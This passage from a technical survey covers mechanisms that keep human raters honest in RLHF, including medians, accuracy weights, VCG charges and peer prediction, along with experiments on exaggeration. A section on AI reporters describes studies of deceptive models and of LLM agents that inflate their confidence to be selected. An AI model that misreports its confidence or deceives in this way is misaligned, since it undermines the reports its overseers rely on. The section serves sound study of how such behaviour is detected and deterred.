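Here d is the number of features, k is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons each rater labels, and C is an unspecified constant. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage term κᵢ is large when rater i's comparisons reveal little about some feature that an achievable model might have. For instance, if both options in every pair she sees contain the same number of warnings, her labels reveal nothing about her weight on warnings. She can't change κᵢ, because it depends on the pairs the operator assigns and not on her labels.

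The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the fitted weights can shift a median and let a rater gain slightly by lying. If the operator collects four times as many comparisons from each rater, the bound on that gain halves.

The second guarantee limits the welfare loss, the gap in welfare between the best achievable model and the chosen one:

welfare loss ≤ C₁ · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C₂ · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

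C₁ and C₂ are again constants. κ* measures only how well the comparisons cover the best model, for the rater whose comparisons cover it worst. The bound holds when all raters are truthful, and also when they follow any weakly dominant strategy, meaning a way of labelling that serves a rater at least as well as any other, whatever the other raters do.

The first term arises because the operator uses a median where welfare depends on the average, and it shrinks as the group grows. The second term comes from estimation error and grows with the group. An operator who doubles the number of raters needs about four times as many comparisons from each of them to hold the second term steady, or eight times as many in total. With 40 raters (k) and 800 comparisons each (n), k/√n alone is about 1.4. If welfare can't exceed 1, the bound would guarantee nothing unless the other factors were small.

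For the first term, the proof also relies on the median weight settling close to the average weight, which can fail when a minority cares intensely. Suppose 60% of college chatbot users put a weight of −1 on mentioning the Pell Grant and 40% put a weight of 5 on it. The average weight is 1.4, but the median is −1 however many users the operator asks, so the chatbot leaves the grant out.

### Voting question by question

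Wojtowicz and colleagues do without the box assumption, but consider only models that repeatedly choose between two options. Under voting by issues, the operator uses each rater's weights only to work out which option she would pick on each question, and then holds a vote. The operator can use any voting rule under which gaining a supporter never makes an option less likely to win, and an option everyone wants always wins. It could settle questions of tone by majority, for example, and require four raters out of five before the model recommends an unusual dose. A rater gains nothing by overstating a preference, because the operator ignores its strength, or by lying about which option she prefers, because that only adds a vote for the other one.

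Random dictatorship, the rule that follows a randomly drawn rater, is a special case in which an option's chance of winning equals the share of raters who prefer it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can reproduce this lottery, exactly or as closely as the operator likes, so the operator doesn't need a separate model for each rater. The operator may give some raters a better chance of being drawn than others if it sets those chances before seeing any reports.

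Random dictatorship left some of the chatbot raters in Wojtowicz and colleagues' study worse off than a model that chose at random would have. So did ordinary RLHF and the welfare-maximising model.

### Weights that follow accuracy

An operator could instead give more influence to raters with a good record. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a rule for training that proceeds in rounds, perhaps one a week. In each round, raters see pairs of answers and report the probability that the first is better. The operator trains on a weighted average of their reports, releases the model, and then observes which answers customers prefer. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and after each round

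new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The squared error is (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they didn't. The step size α sets how harshly the operator punishes errors.

This formula rewards honest forecasts. A rater who believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.30 if she reports 100%. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. If her beliefs are right and every question is like this one, she ends up with about three times as much weight by reporting honestly as by always reporting 100%.

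Small changes to the formula can bring back the incentive to exaggerate. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a platform that awards a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A worker whose true estimate is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly and 0.6 from reporting 80% or more. The paper also proves that Hedge, a standard method that multiplies each weight by exp(−η × squared error), can reward workers for misreporting their beliefs. With η at 1, a worker whose true estimate is 70% does best by reporting about 81%, though the exaggeration shrinks as η does. Another common method estimates reliability from agreement among the workers, so a worker can gain weight by siding with the majority.

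Hao and Duan assess their rule by its regret, the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. For N raters and T rounds, regret is at most 3√(T · ln N / 2). With five raters, this bound averages 0.27 per round over 100 rounds and 0.027 per round over 10,000. With a plain average or a median, regret can grow in proportion to T, because neither shifts weight towards the most accurate rater.

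The two papers use the same formula but measure accuracy differently. The 2024 paper judges raters by how well their reports match customers' preferences, while the 2026 paper judges them against a physical fact that the platform can check later. For example, drivers might report whether a road is congested, which the platform then checks using sensors in the road surface. If the check is wrong with probability at most ε, a worker's best report is within ε of her true belief, and average regret rises by at most 2ε. Hao and Duan also show that an accurate newcomer eventually overtakes an established but less accurate worker, and they design a version for platforms that can hear from only one worker per round.

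Their tests involve no human raters. The 2024 paper uses randomly generated preferences. In a 2026 simulation with five workers, the most accurate worker held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan then used beliefs derived from radio measurements to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were busy. Their rule corrected more of the original model's mistakes than the methods they compared it with.

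The operator's choice of standard matters a great deal for an honest rater with unusual values. Suppose a nurse is 90% sure that an answer with a liver warning is better, but only 20% of customers prefer it. Under the 2024 rule, her expected squared error is 0.65, compared with 0.16 for a rater who reports 20%. After 100 rounds of such questions, with α still at 0.12, she has less than 1/400 of that rater's weight. To keep her influence, she would have to report what customers like instead of what she thinks.

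Hao and Duan avoid this conflict by assuming that each rater's preference is also her belief about what customers will prefer, so their theorem shows that raters will forecast honestly. An operator might reasonably ask for forecasts, but it would then learn customers' tastes rather than the nurse's medical judgment.

The 2026 rule charges the nurse nothing for her values if she is right about the traffic. However, neither sensors nor test items with known answers can settle how cautious a model should be, so the rule works best on questions that depend little on people's values.

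Both papers also assume that raters want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about the resulting model. Such a rater could build up weight through honest reports and then use it to exaggerate on the questions that matter most to her. In the final round she has no future weight to protect, so the rule doesn't discourage her from reporting 100%. Other rules also depend on what raters want. Even the median stops being truthful in the 2024 paper, which assumes that raters want the operator to pick their own reports.

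### Charging for influence

Economists have a general method for making honesty pay, called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each participant pays the loss that her report causes the others:

charge = the others' best total without her − the others' total under the chosen result

Suppose three hospital departments share one model and must choose between a cautious version and a brief one. They value the versions as follows, in thousands of dollars:

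| Department | Cautious model | Brief model |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 9 | 0 |
| Emergency | 0 | 5 |
| Surgery | 0 | 3 |

With honest reports, the cautious model wins, 9 to 8. Without the pharmacy, the brief model would have won, which is worth 8 to the other two departments combined. The pharmacy therefore pays 8 and has a net gain of 1. The emergency and surgery departments pay nothing because neither changed the result.

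Now suppose the emergency department claims that the brief model is worth 10 to it. The brief model wins, 13 to 9. Without the emergency department, the cautious model would have won, and the other two would have received a total of 9 instead of 3. The emergency department therefore pays the difference, 6, for a result worth 5 to it, and loses 1 by lying. With no charge, it would have gained 5 by lying.

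In effect, the other departments' reports set a price for each version, and a department's own report affects only which version is chosen. The emergency department can have the cautious model for free or the brief model for 6, and reporting honestly gets it whichever is worth more to it after the charge. The pharmacy would still pay 8 if it claimed a value of 90.

The protection fails if participants collude. If the emergency and surgery departments both claim 10, the brief model wins 20 to 9. It would still have won if either had stayed away, so neither pays anything, and the pharmacy loses a model worth 9 to it. As Hao and Duan note, the median on a single scale is safe even against colluding groups when each rater has a single favourite point.

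*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as departments or hospitals. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximises total reward across all members, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without charges, a group that values every answer, but not equally, can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least. With VCG charges, adjusted for the drift penalty, each group does best by reporting its size and reward model honestly. No honest group pays more than the model is worth to it.

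The company has little freedom to choose a different charge. For common drift penalties, Sun and colleagues prove that any other charge that keeps honesty optimal differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect. If the reward model the company uses is off by at most ε on every answer, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. The method only works if the company maximises a sum, so it doesn't extend to MaxMin-RLHF.

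To calculate a group's charge, the company has to know which model it would have trained without that group, which takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can look for a substitute among the versions it saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may require the company to pay the group.

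The researchers tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, an open language model from 2023, with two simulated groups at a time. In one test, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. To save computation, the researchers trained one model for each goal and chose among blends of the two. Without charges, a group could get a model it preferred by overstating its size or by shifting its reported reward model away from the other group's. After charges, honest reporting gave a group its best result in every reported case. The simulated groups followed fixed strategies, so the test confirms the arithmetic of the charges but doesn't show how people would respond to them.

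Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, design similar charges for individual raters who report probabilities. Their example shows how much a single rater can gain without charges under a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. In it, one rater puts 60% on the first of two answers, and everyone else puts 20% on it. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets a third. If the lone rater instead reports about 87%, the first answer gets the 60% she wanted, however many people disagree with her.

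All these calculations require people to state what an outcome is worth to them, which many can't do. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) uses only comparisons. Its example is an electricity grid where households need to shift some of their heating or cooling. Households can say which of two schedules they prefer, even if they can't put a price on the discomfort. The planner chooses the most informative comparisons, fits each household's costs with the Bradley–Terry formula, and calculates VCG payments from the fitted costs.

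After K comparisons per household, the most a household can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to d/√K, where d is again the number of features. If the planner alternates between asking questions and making allocations over T rounds, the total gain grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the gain per round tends to zero.

In a simulated market with 1,000 comparisons per household, Landolt and colleagues compared VCG with a simpler scheme that pays households the costs they claim. The true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5. A household that overstated its parameters by 0.1 gained at most 0.19 under the simpler scheme and 0.03 under VCG. If it overstated them by 0.2, it gained at most 0.22 under the simpler scheme and 0.01 under VCG.

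Landolt and colleagues assume that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that the planner knows how consistently each household chooses. The second assumption matters because comparisons show only how often someone picks each option. A careless household picks its preferred schedule less reliably, so a planner who didn't know it was careless would conclude that the household cares less than it does. Ratings of chatbot answers would raise the same problem, since an operator could easily mistake a tired rater for an indifferent one.

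### Whether raters should pay

Park and colleagues think charges are reasonable when everyone has to share one model. They suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that an AI company could adjust what it pays each rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, and Hao and Duan say that they complicate billing.

A company could pay its contractors a fixed fee and deduct the charges from it. This wouldn't weaken the incentives, because a rater's report can't change her fixed fee. But calculating exact charges for 40 contractors would take 40 extra training runs, and the contractors would have to trust a deduction they couldn't check. The scheme seems much more workable for a few organisations that share a model. They have budgets, they can put a price on the model's behaviour, and they expect to split the cost of training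 anyway.

The charges also produce income that is awkward to handle. In the hospital example, returning the pharmacy's charge of 8 to the other departments would give them a reason to report whatever raised that charge. If the operator keeps the money, it profits from disagreement among its raters. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments need not balance and can leave the planner with a loss.

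Fairness is a harder problem, because VCG measures how much people care by how much they would pay. Suppose eight well-off users of a college chatbot would each pay $5 to keep the Pell Grant out of its answers, and two low-income users could each afford $10 to keep it in. The chatbot leaves the grant out, $40 to $20, although missing it could cost either low-income user thousands of dollars. Averaging ratings at least gives rich and poor users the same scale.

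Charges also assume that a rating reflects what the rater wants for herself. The nurse who gives the painkiller answer a 5 may be thinking of patients she will never meet. If the other raters disagree with her, she pays for moving the model away from what they want, while the patients who benefit pay nothing. She might reasonably decide to keep quiet, and the operator would lose a warning it needed.

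None of these rules does anything about a sole rater who exaggerates in order to teach. For groups of raters, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the operator needs to know | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median on one scale | Each rater's preferred point | No gain from misreporting if each rater has a single favourite point | Ignores how strongly people feel |
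| Pessimistic Median of MLEs (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Who gave each label, the relevant features, and many comparisons per rater | A gain from misreporting that shrinks with more data, and near-best welfare if the median weight is close to the average | Fails if features trade off against each other; can override an intense minority |
| Voting by issues, including random dictatorship (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | The relevant features and the two-option questions the model will face | No gain from misreporting | Ignores how strongly people feel; random dictatorship can lose nearly all achievable welfare |
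| Weights based on customers' preferences (Hao and Duan, 2024) | What customers turn out to prefer | Honest forecasts earn the most weight; average regret tends to zero | Sidelines honest raters with unusual values |
| Weights based on physical facts (Hao and Duan, 2026) | The facts, after a delay | The same, with a small loss if the checks contain errors | Can't handle questions of value |
| VCG with reported reward models (Sun and colleagues) | Each group's size and reward model, valued in money | Honesty is best for each group, whatever the others report | One extra training run per group; open to collusion; favours those who can pay |
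| VCG with comparisons (Landolt and colleagues) | The relevant features and how consistently each person chooses | A gain from misreporting that shrinks with more comparisons | Many comparisons per person; payments may not balance |

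## Peer prediction: paying raters by comparing their reports

The operator can use Hao and Duan's accuracy weights only if it can later check how accurate the ratings were. When it can't, as with ratings of how cautious a model should be, it can only compare one person's rating with another person's rating of the same answer. Paying raters based on these comparisons is called peer prediction.

The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever they agree, a rule that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced peer prediction, explains the flaw in this rule with an example about product reviews. The same numbers can be applied to medical answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are sound and half are flawed, and each rater independently judges a sound answer safe 85% of the time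 and a flawed one safe 45% of the time.

A rater reads an answer and thinks it is unsafe. Her impression raises the probability that the answer is flawed, but there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will find it safe. If the operator pays her for agreeing with that rater, she earns more on average by reporting "safe". Paying for agreement therefore encourages raters to report the view they expect most others to take, and this incentive is strongest when a rater has noticed a problem that people usually miss.

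### Scoring a report as a prediction

Miller and colleagues pay each rater for how well her report predicts another rater's report. The operator does the predicting for her. If she reports "unsafe", it forecasts a 54% chance that a second rater will say "safe". If she reports "safe", the forecast is 71%. The operator then looks at what the second rater said and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects the highest score when the forecast matches her true beliefs. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result:

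score = ln P(second rater's report | first rater's report)

For the rater who thinks the answer is unsafe, the two options compare as follows:

- Reporting "unsafe": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- Reporting "safe": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

She now does slightly better by being honest. The scores are negative, but the operator can add a fixed amount so that nobody owes money. It can also multiply all the scores by a constant so that reading is worth the effort. In this example, a rater who reads each answer expects to score only about 0.024 more than one who always reports "safe" without reading. If she values the effort of reading at 10 cents, each point has to be worth a little over $4.

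The result is an equilibrium, so it holds for each rater provided the others are honest. The operator must know how often raters find sound and flawed answers safe, and the raters must share those beliefs. Different judgments must lead to different forecasts. Raters must also be indifferent to risk, although Miller and colleagues suggest ways to relax this requirement, such as paying in lottery tickets or averaging the scores against several peers.

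### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a scheme for operators who don't know these probabilities, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives her own answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each answer. A rater who answers k receives

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of raters who answered k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is her own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The first term rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions and is highest, at zero, when hers are exactly right.

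Honest reports earn more on average because people reasonably treat their own judgment as evidence about other people's. In the example above, suppose a large group rates one answer and everyone is honest. If the answer is flawed, 55% of raters call it unsafe and the average prediction is 37.5%, so "unsafe" earns ln(0.55 / 0.375), or 0.38. If the answer is sound, 15% call it unsafe and the average prediction is 31%, so "unsafe" earns −0.73. A rater who finds the answer unsafe believes there is a 79% chance that it is flawed. She therefore expects to earn 0.15 from reporting "unsafe" and −0.19 from reporting "safe", even though she thinks the next rater is more likely than not to disagree with her.

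The truth serum also assumes that raters start from common beliefs. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that its guarantees require the number of raters on each question to grow without limit, which rules it out for an operator who collects three ratings per answer. A later version works for small groups, but it lets everybody earn the maximum by blindly giving the same answer.

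### Scoring several items together

Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution is to compare raters across many items. An operator who looks at a single item can't tell whether two raters agree because they both read the answer or because they both always click "unsafe", but their labels on other items can show the difference. The scheme pays two raters for agreeing on an item they share, then subtracts the agreement the operator would expect anyway, given how often each rater uses each label on other items.

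Suppose two honest raters both say "unsafe" on 40% of shared items and both say "safe" on 30%. On the remaining 30% they split, half of the time one way and half the other. They agree on 70% of items. Each says "unsafe" 55% of the time, so if their ratings were unrelated they would still agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The difference is 0.195. If the second rater stays honest, the first rater's options are:

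| What the first rater does | Agreement on shared items | Agreement expected by chance | Score per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Always says "unsafe" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Turns half of her "safe" judgments into "unsafe" | 0.625 | 0.5275 | 0.0975 |
| Swaps the two labels | 0.30 | 0.495 | −0.195 |

A rater loses pay in proportion to how much she exaggerates. The operator needs only two ratings per item and doesn't have to know any probabilities in advance.

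The theorem covers questions with two possible answers. It assumes that items are alike before anyone reads them, that each has a true quality even if nobody can check it, and that a rater who tries is right at least half the time. Then trying and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. If there is also some chance, however small, that each item's raters include a trustworthy person who does better than guessing, this equilibrium is essentially the only one. The operator doesn't need to know who that person is.

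Ratings on a five-point scale need a more general rule. Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, propose correlated agreement, which counts two reports as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. A 4 and a 5 might therefore match. The operator can either know in advance which pairs of answers go together or learn this from enough reports, though learning it makes the guarantee slightly weaker (*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, 2020).

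Shnayder and colleagues call correlated agreement "informed truthful", meaning that no combination of strategies pays more in equilibrium than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than reporting without looking. But some lies may pay as much as honesty, and the painkiller rater's can be one of them. Suppose that when one rater sees a problem, her peer tends to see one too, so that any two ratings from 2 to 5 count as agreeing. A 2 then matches the same peer reports as a 5, so she can report every 2 as a 5 without losing money, and even a tiny stake in the model would be enough to make her do it.

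*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) offers a stronger guarantee, that honesty is each rater's best strategy whatever the others do. The scheme needs twice as many shared tasks as there are possible answers, so a five-point scale needs ten.

### When the rater also cares about the model

All these theorems assume that raters want only the payment. A rater who also has a stake in the outcome weighs two things. Let V be the value she places on getting the model she wants instead of the one she would otherwise get, and let q be the increase in the probability of getting it if she lies. Lying gives her the expected payment for a liar plus qV, so she prefers honesty only if

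expected payment if honest − expected payment if lying > q × V

The payment she loses by lying must exceed her stake multiplied by her influence.

In the example with two raters, reporting "unsafe" for an answer the rater judged "safe" lowers her score by 0.433 points on average. Suppose a contractor rates 800 answers and does this for 200 of them, losing about 87 points. If this makes the cautious model 10 percentage points more likely and she would pay $200 to get that model, lying is worth $20 to her. The operator can keep her honest by paying more than 23 cents a point, because the points she would lose are then worth more than $20. She earns 156 points by rating all 800 answers honestly, so the operator would pay her about $36, which it could easily afford.

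If she values the cautious model at $20,000, the price rises to $23 a point and the bill to $3,600. A well-meaning rater could have a stake that large if she valued the cautious model at only two cents for each of a million users. The incentive therefore works better on raters with a small personal interest than on those who exaggerate for the sake of many others.

Hiring more raters doesn't reduce the total the operator pays if doubling the number of raters halves each one's influence, because each rater then needs half as much money.

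Miller and colleagues note that an operator can scale up the payments to outweigh any conflict of interest up to a size chosen in advance, though this may also make raters work harder than the ratings are worth. To choose that size, the operator has to guess how large the raters' outside stakes are. VCG charges avoid the guess because they are calculated from the other participants' reports.

The condition above suits a rater with two options. A rater who can exaggerate by degrees will nearly always exaggerate a little. Suppose she reports a probability, and the operator deducts η times the squared error. Overstating her belief by d lowers her expected payment by ηd². If influence grows steadily with the report, so that each unit of exaggeration is worth s to her, her net gain is sd − ηd². This is largest at

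d = s / (2η)

If η is $1 and s is 20 cents, she overstates by 0.10, so she reports 70% when she believes 60%. Doubling the payment halves the exaggeration, but no increase removes it entirely, because a very small exaggeration barely reduces her pay.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, adds a further requirement, for schemes in which a report can affect the standard used to judge it. In this analysis of paid advice, honesty is safe if

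payment lost by lying > D + 2Lε

D is the most an adviser could gain from changing the decision, which corresponds to qV. L measures how sensitive the payment is to the standard, and is at most the gap between the highest and lowest payments. ε is the most the actual standard can differ from one that her report doesn't directly affect. If payments range from $0 to $1, lying costs her at least 4 cents and D is 1 cent, then ε must stay below 1.5%. Larger payments can outweigh D, but they also raise L, so they can't make up for a standard contaminated by her own report. An operator that scored raters against a reward model trained on their own ratings would have this problem. Scoring each rater only against other people's ratings avoids it.

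### Coordinated reports and rare views

Raters can also defeat a payment scheme by coordinating. In Miller and colleagues' example, honest raters score −0.63 on average. If everyone always reports "safe", each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, and no rater gains by being the only one to report something else. The operator then pays more for reports that carry no information.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme doesn't reward blind agreement, but raters could still gain by agreeing on a rule. Suppose a patients' group decides to mark an answer "unsafe" whenever it lacks a warning about liver disease, and half the answers lack one. Two members always agree on shared items, and they would agree half the time by chance, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per item, compared with 0.195 for honest reporting. The members are paid more and also get a more cautious model. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it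 assumes that raters have only their own noisy impressions of quality to go on.

The rule pays this well only when group members are compared with each other. Miller and colleagues propose choosing each rater's peer at random after the ratings are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and asking an outside expert to check doubtful cases. These measures should work against a small group, but they do little if most raters have read the same campaign leaflet or independently settled on the same shortcut.

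These schemes can also underpay an honest rater with a rare view. The truth serum rewards a minority answer only if the answer is more common than people predicted. If a nurse sees a danger that 1% of raters recognise, and the average prediction was 5%, the first term of her score is ln(0.01 / 0.05), or −1.6. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, she would earn close to nothing if her judgments were unrelated to her peers'. If she knows how laypeople rate, she could earn the usual 0.195 by ignoring her training and rating as they would.

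Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an economist on a review panel can guess what the computer scientists will think. If she is asked only for her own opinion, she may shift it towards theirs. Miller and colleagues suggest asking her to rate each proposal separately from each discipline's point of view. They also suggest collecting raters' background beliefs when these differ from the operator's, preferably before the rater sees the item. An operator could also compare nurses only with other nurses, if it hires enough of them and knows which raters are nurses.

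Raters must also trust that the payment rule rewards honesty on average. An honest rater will sometimes lose money because her peer was careless, and she may conclude that she was wrong to report honestly.

### Experiments with people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled online experiment on whether people paid by peer prediction settle on honest reporting. More than 3,000 people took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the game's Halloween story, a group of children visits one of two kinds of house, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each child secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays according to everyone's claims. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others'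 earlier claims. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

Under one payment rule, honest players could expect $0.91 a round, but they would get $1.20 or $1.50 if everyone claimed the same candy. When unanimity paid more than honesty, as it did here, most players coordinated on claims unrelated to their candy. Gao and colleagues then tried rules that removed the reward for unanimity. One rule paid each player only $0.15 when all four made the same claim, while honest players could expect $0.50. Players stopped making unanimous claims but did not become honest. When people played without peer prediction, most consistently told the truth.

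Gao and colleagues conclude that these payments can do harm when reporting honestly takes no more effort than reporting strategically. The experiment was a hard test in some ways. The story made misreporting acceptable, and players learned from each other's claims over many rounds, whereas raters usually see nobody else's labels. Players also learned which candy they had without any effort, so the experiment couldn't show the payments' main benefit, which is to make people read carefully. In another way the test was easier, because nobody in the game cared what the clown concluded, and the payments still failed.

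Results for the truth serum are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which John and colleagues asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. Those who answered under the truth serum admitted to more than a control group did. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, gave people a list that included invented items and asked which ones they recognised. People paid by the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found more honest answers under the truth serum in large online surveys where the researchers knew what distribution of answers to expect.

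These studies mostly asked people for facts about themselves, which they could report without working anything out. The participants also had no easy way to coordinate. Outside surveys, *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) used a public polling platform to compare peer prediction with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Peer prediction performed about as well and could handle a wider range of questions.

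The tests most useful to an operator are those in which the people reporting have a real stake in the result. *Paying for the Truth*, a field experiment in India, had farmers report on their neighbours and told them that the reports would decide who received cash prizes. The researchers varied whether they paid the farmers for accuracy. A farmer paid for accuracy has to weigh that payment against a neighbour's prize, just as a rater with views about medicines has to weigh payment against steering the model.

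### AI systems as reporters

Researchers have begun to apply these payments to language models, with the score serving as the training reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after seeing another's, and the second model earns

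score = ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps to predict what other models will say. The expert model that scores the answers can be weak. In the main training test, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model, on 50,000 deceptive answers and then tried to repair the damage. They collected answers to about 37,000 questions from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and had a 135-million-parameter expert score them. They then trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring answers, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well.

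In evaluation tests, models acting as direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still detected deception when the size gap exceeded a hundredfold, and it generally improved as the gap widened. It took roughly twice as much computing time as a judge to score 37,000 questions.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem again assumes that all participants share the same background beliefs, though they prove an approximate version for large, diverse pools whose beliefs differ. They leave the problem of collusion largely unsolved, and copies of one model could presumably coordinate better than strangers on Mechanical Turk. But the theory fits this use better than it fits human raters in one respect. Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, so unless the model has acquired other goals, it has no outside stake for the score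 to outweigh.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, study models that do have something else to gain. Six AI agents each found material for a web search and reported how confident they were that it was relevant. The system used only the material from the two agents that reported the most confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's material and initial confidence, then asked it to report again under different incentives. Telling agents that they would benefit from being selected raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral request. Of the agents that could be selected only by exaggerating, 95.8% reported enough confidence to cross the cutoff.

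Zhou and colleagues then added a proper scoring rule based on squared error, which penalised agents for overconfidence. The rise in confidence shrank to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. They explain this with a version of the payment condition. If an agent must overstate its confidence by d to be selected, and selection is worth b, exaggeration pays whenever

b > ηd²

An agent just below the cutoff needs only a small d. If the agent is 0.05 below it and η is 1, any benefit above 0.0025 makes exaggeration worthwhile.

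These agents had to estimate what each report would earn. In a further test, Zhou and colleagues gave them a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every possible report. Under the plain scoring rule, 75.3% of agents now crossed the cutoff, so manipulation was more common when agents had better information about the incentives. With the same tool, the figure fell to 2.1% when the system also deducted the exact benefit of being selected, and to 0.8% when it added a VCG-style charge and a reward for material that proved relevant.

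The deduction works because the system itself provides the benefit and can calculate its size. Zhou and colleagues exclude outside benefits that the system can't observe, and they warn that even a small uncompensated benefit can bring back exaggeration near the cutoff. An operator who hires a nurse to rate medical answers can't deduct what a safer model is worth to her, because only she knows the amount.

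## Experiments on whether people exaggerate to influence a result

Before an operator spends money on preventing exaggeration, it needs to know how often people exaggerate when they have a reason to. This is hard to learn from real ratings because the judgment behind each rating is hidden. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by giving each participant a preference, telling her which result will earn her the most money. They then know what an honest report would be and can count the departures from it.

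### Averages and medians

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, used this method to compare two ways of pooling reports. In October 2015, they put 120 people, mainly students, in groups of five at a laboratory at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Each group had to divide 100 units of money among three projects. The researchers gave each member an ideal division, and each member then proposed a division to the group.

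Half the groups got the average of the five proposals. The others got a normalised median, for which the computer took the middle proposal for each project and then scaled the three figures so that they added up to 100. Members earned more the closer the result came to their ideal:

payment in cents = 10 + 760 / (4 + d)

Here d is the sum of the differences between the result and a member's ideal across the three projects. A member earned €2 if the result matched their ideal exactly and 32 cents if d was 30. For each of three sets of ideals, groups played five rounds with members knowing only their own ideal, then three with members knowing everyone's. After each round, members saw the result but not each other's proposals.

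One set of ideals looked like this:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's ideal | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Voter 2's ideal | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Voter 3's ideal | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Voter 4's ideal | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Voter 5's ideal | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Average if all are honest | 23 | 22.6 | 54.4 |
| Normalised median if all are honest | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

Under averaging, theory predicts that all five voters will put the whole 100 units on their favourite project, which produces a result of 20, 20 and 60. If the others are honest, voter 1 gains 36 cents a round by exaggerating and putting everything on project 3, while voter 5 gains only about one cent by exaggerating.

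Under averaging, only 5.7% of proposals were honest, meaning that they matched the voter's ideal. This figure excludes the one role in which theory predicted honesty. When members knew only their own ideals, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round with a new set of ideals to 2% in the fifth. Not all the other proposals were exaggerations, because a voter who rounded an ideal of 8 to 10 also counted as dishonest.

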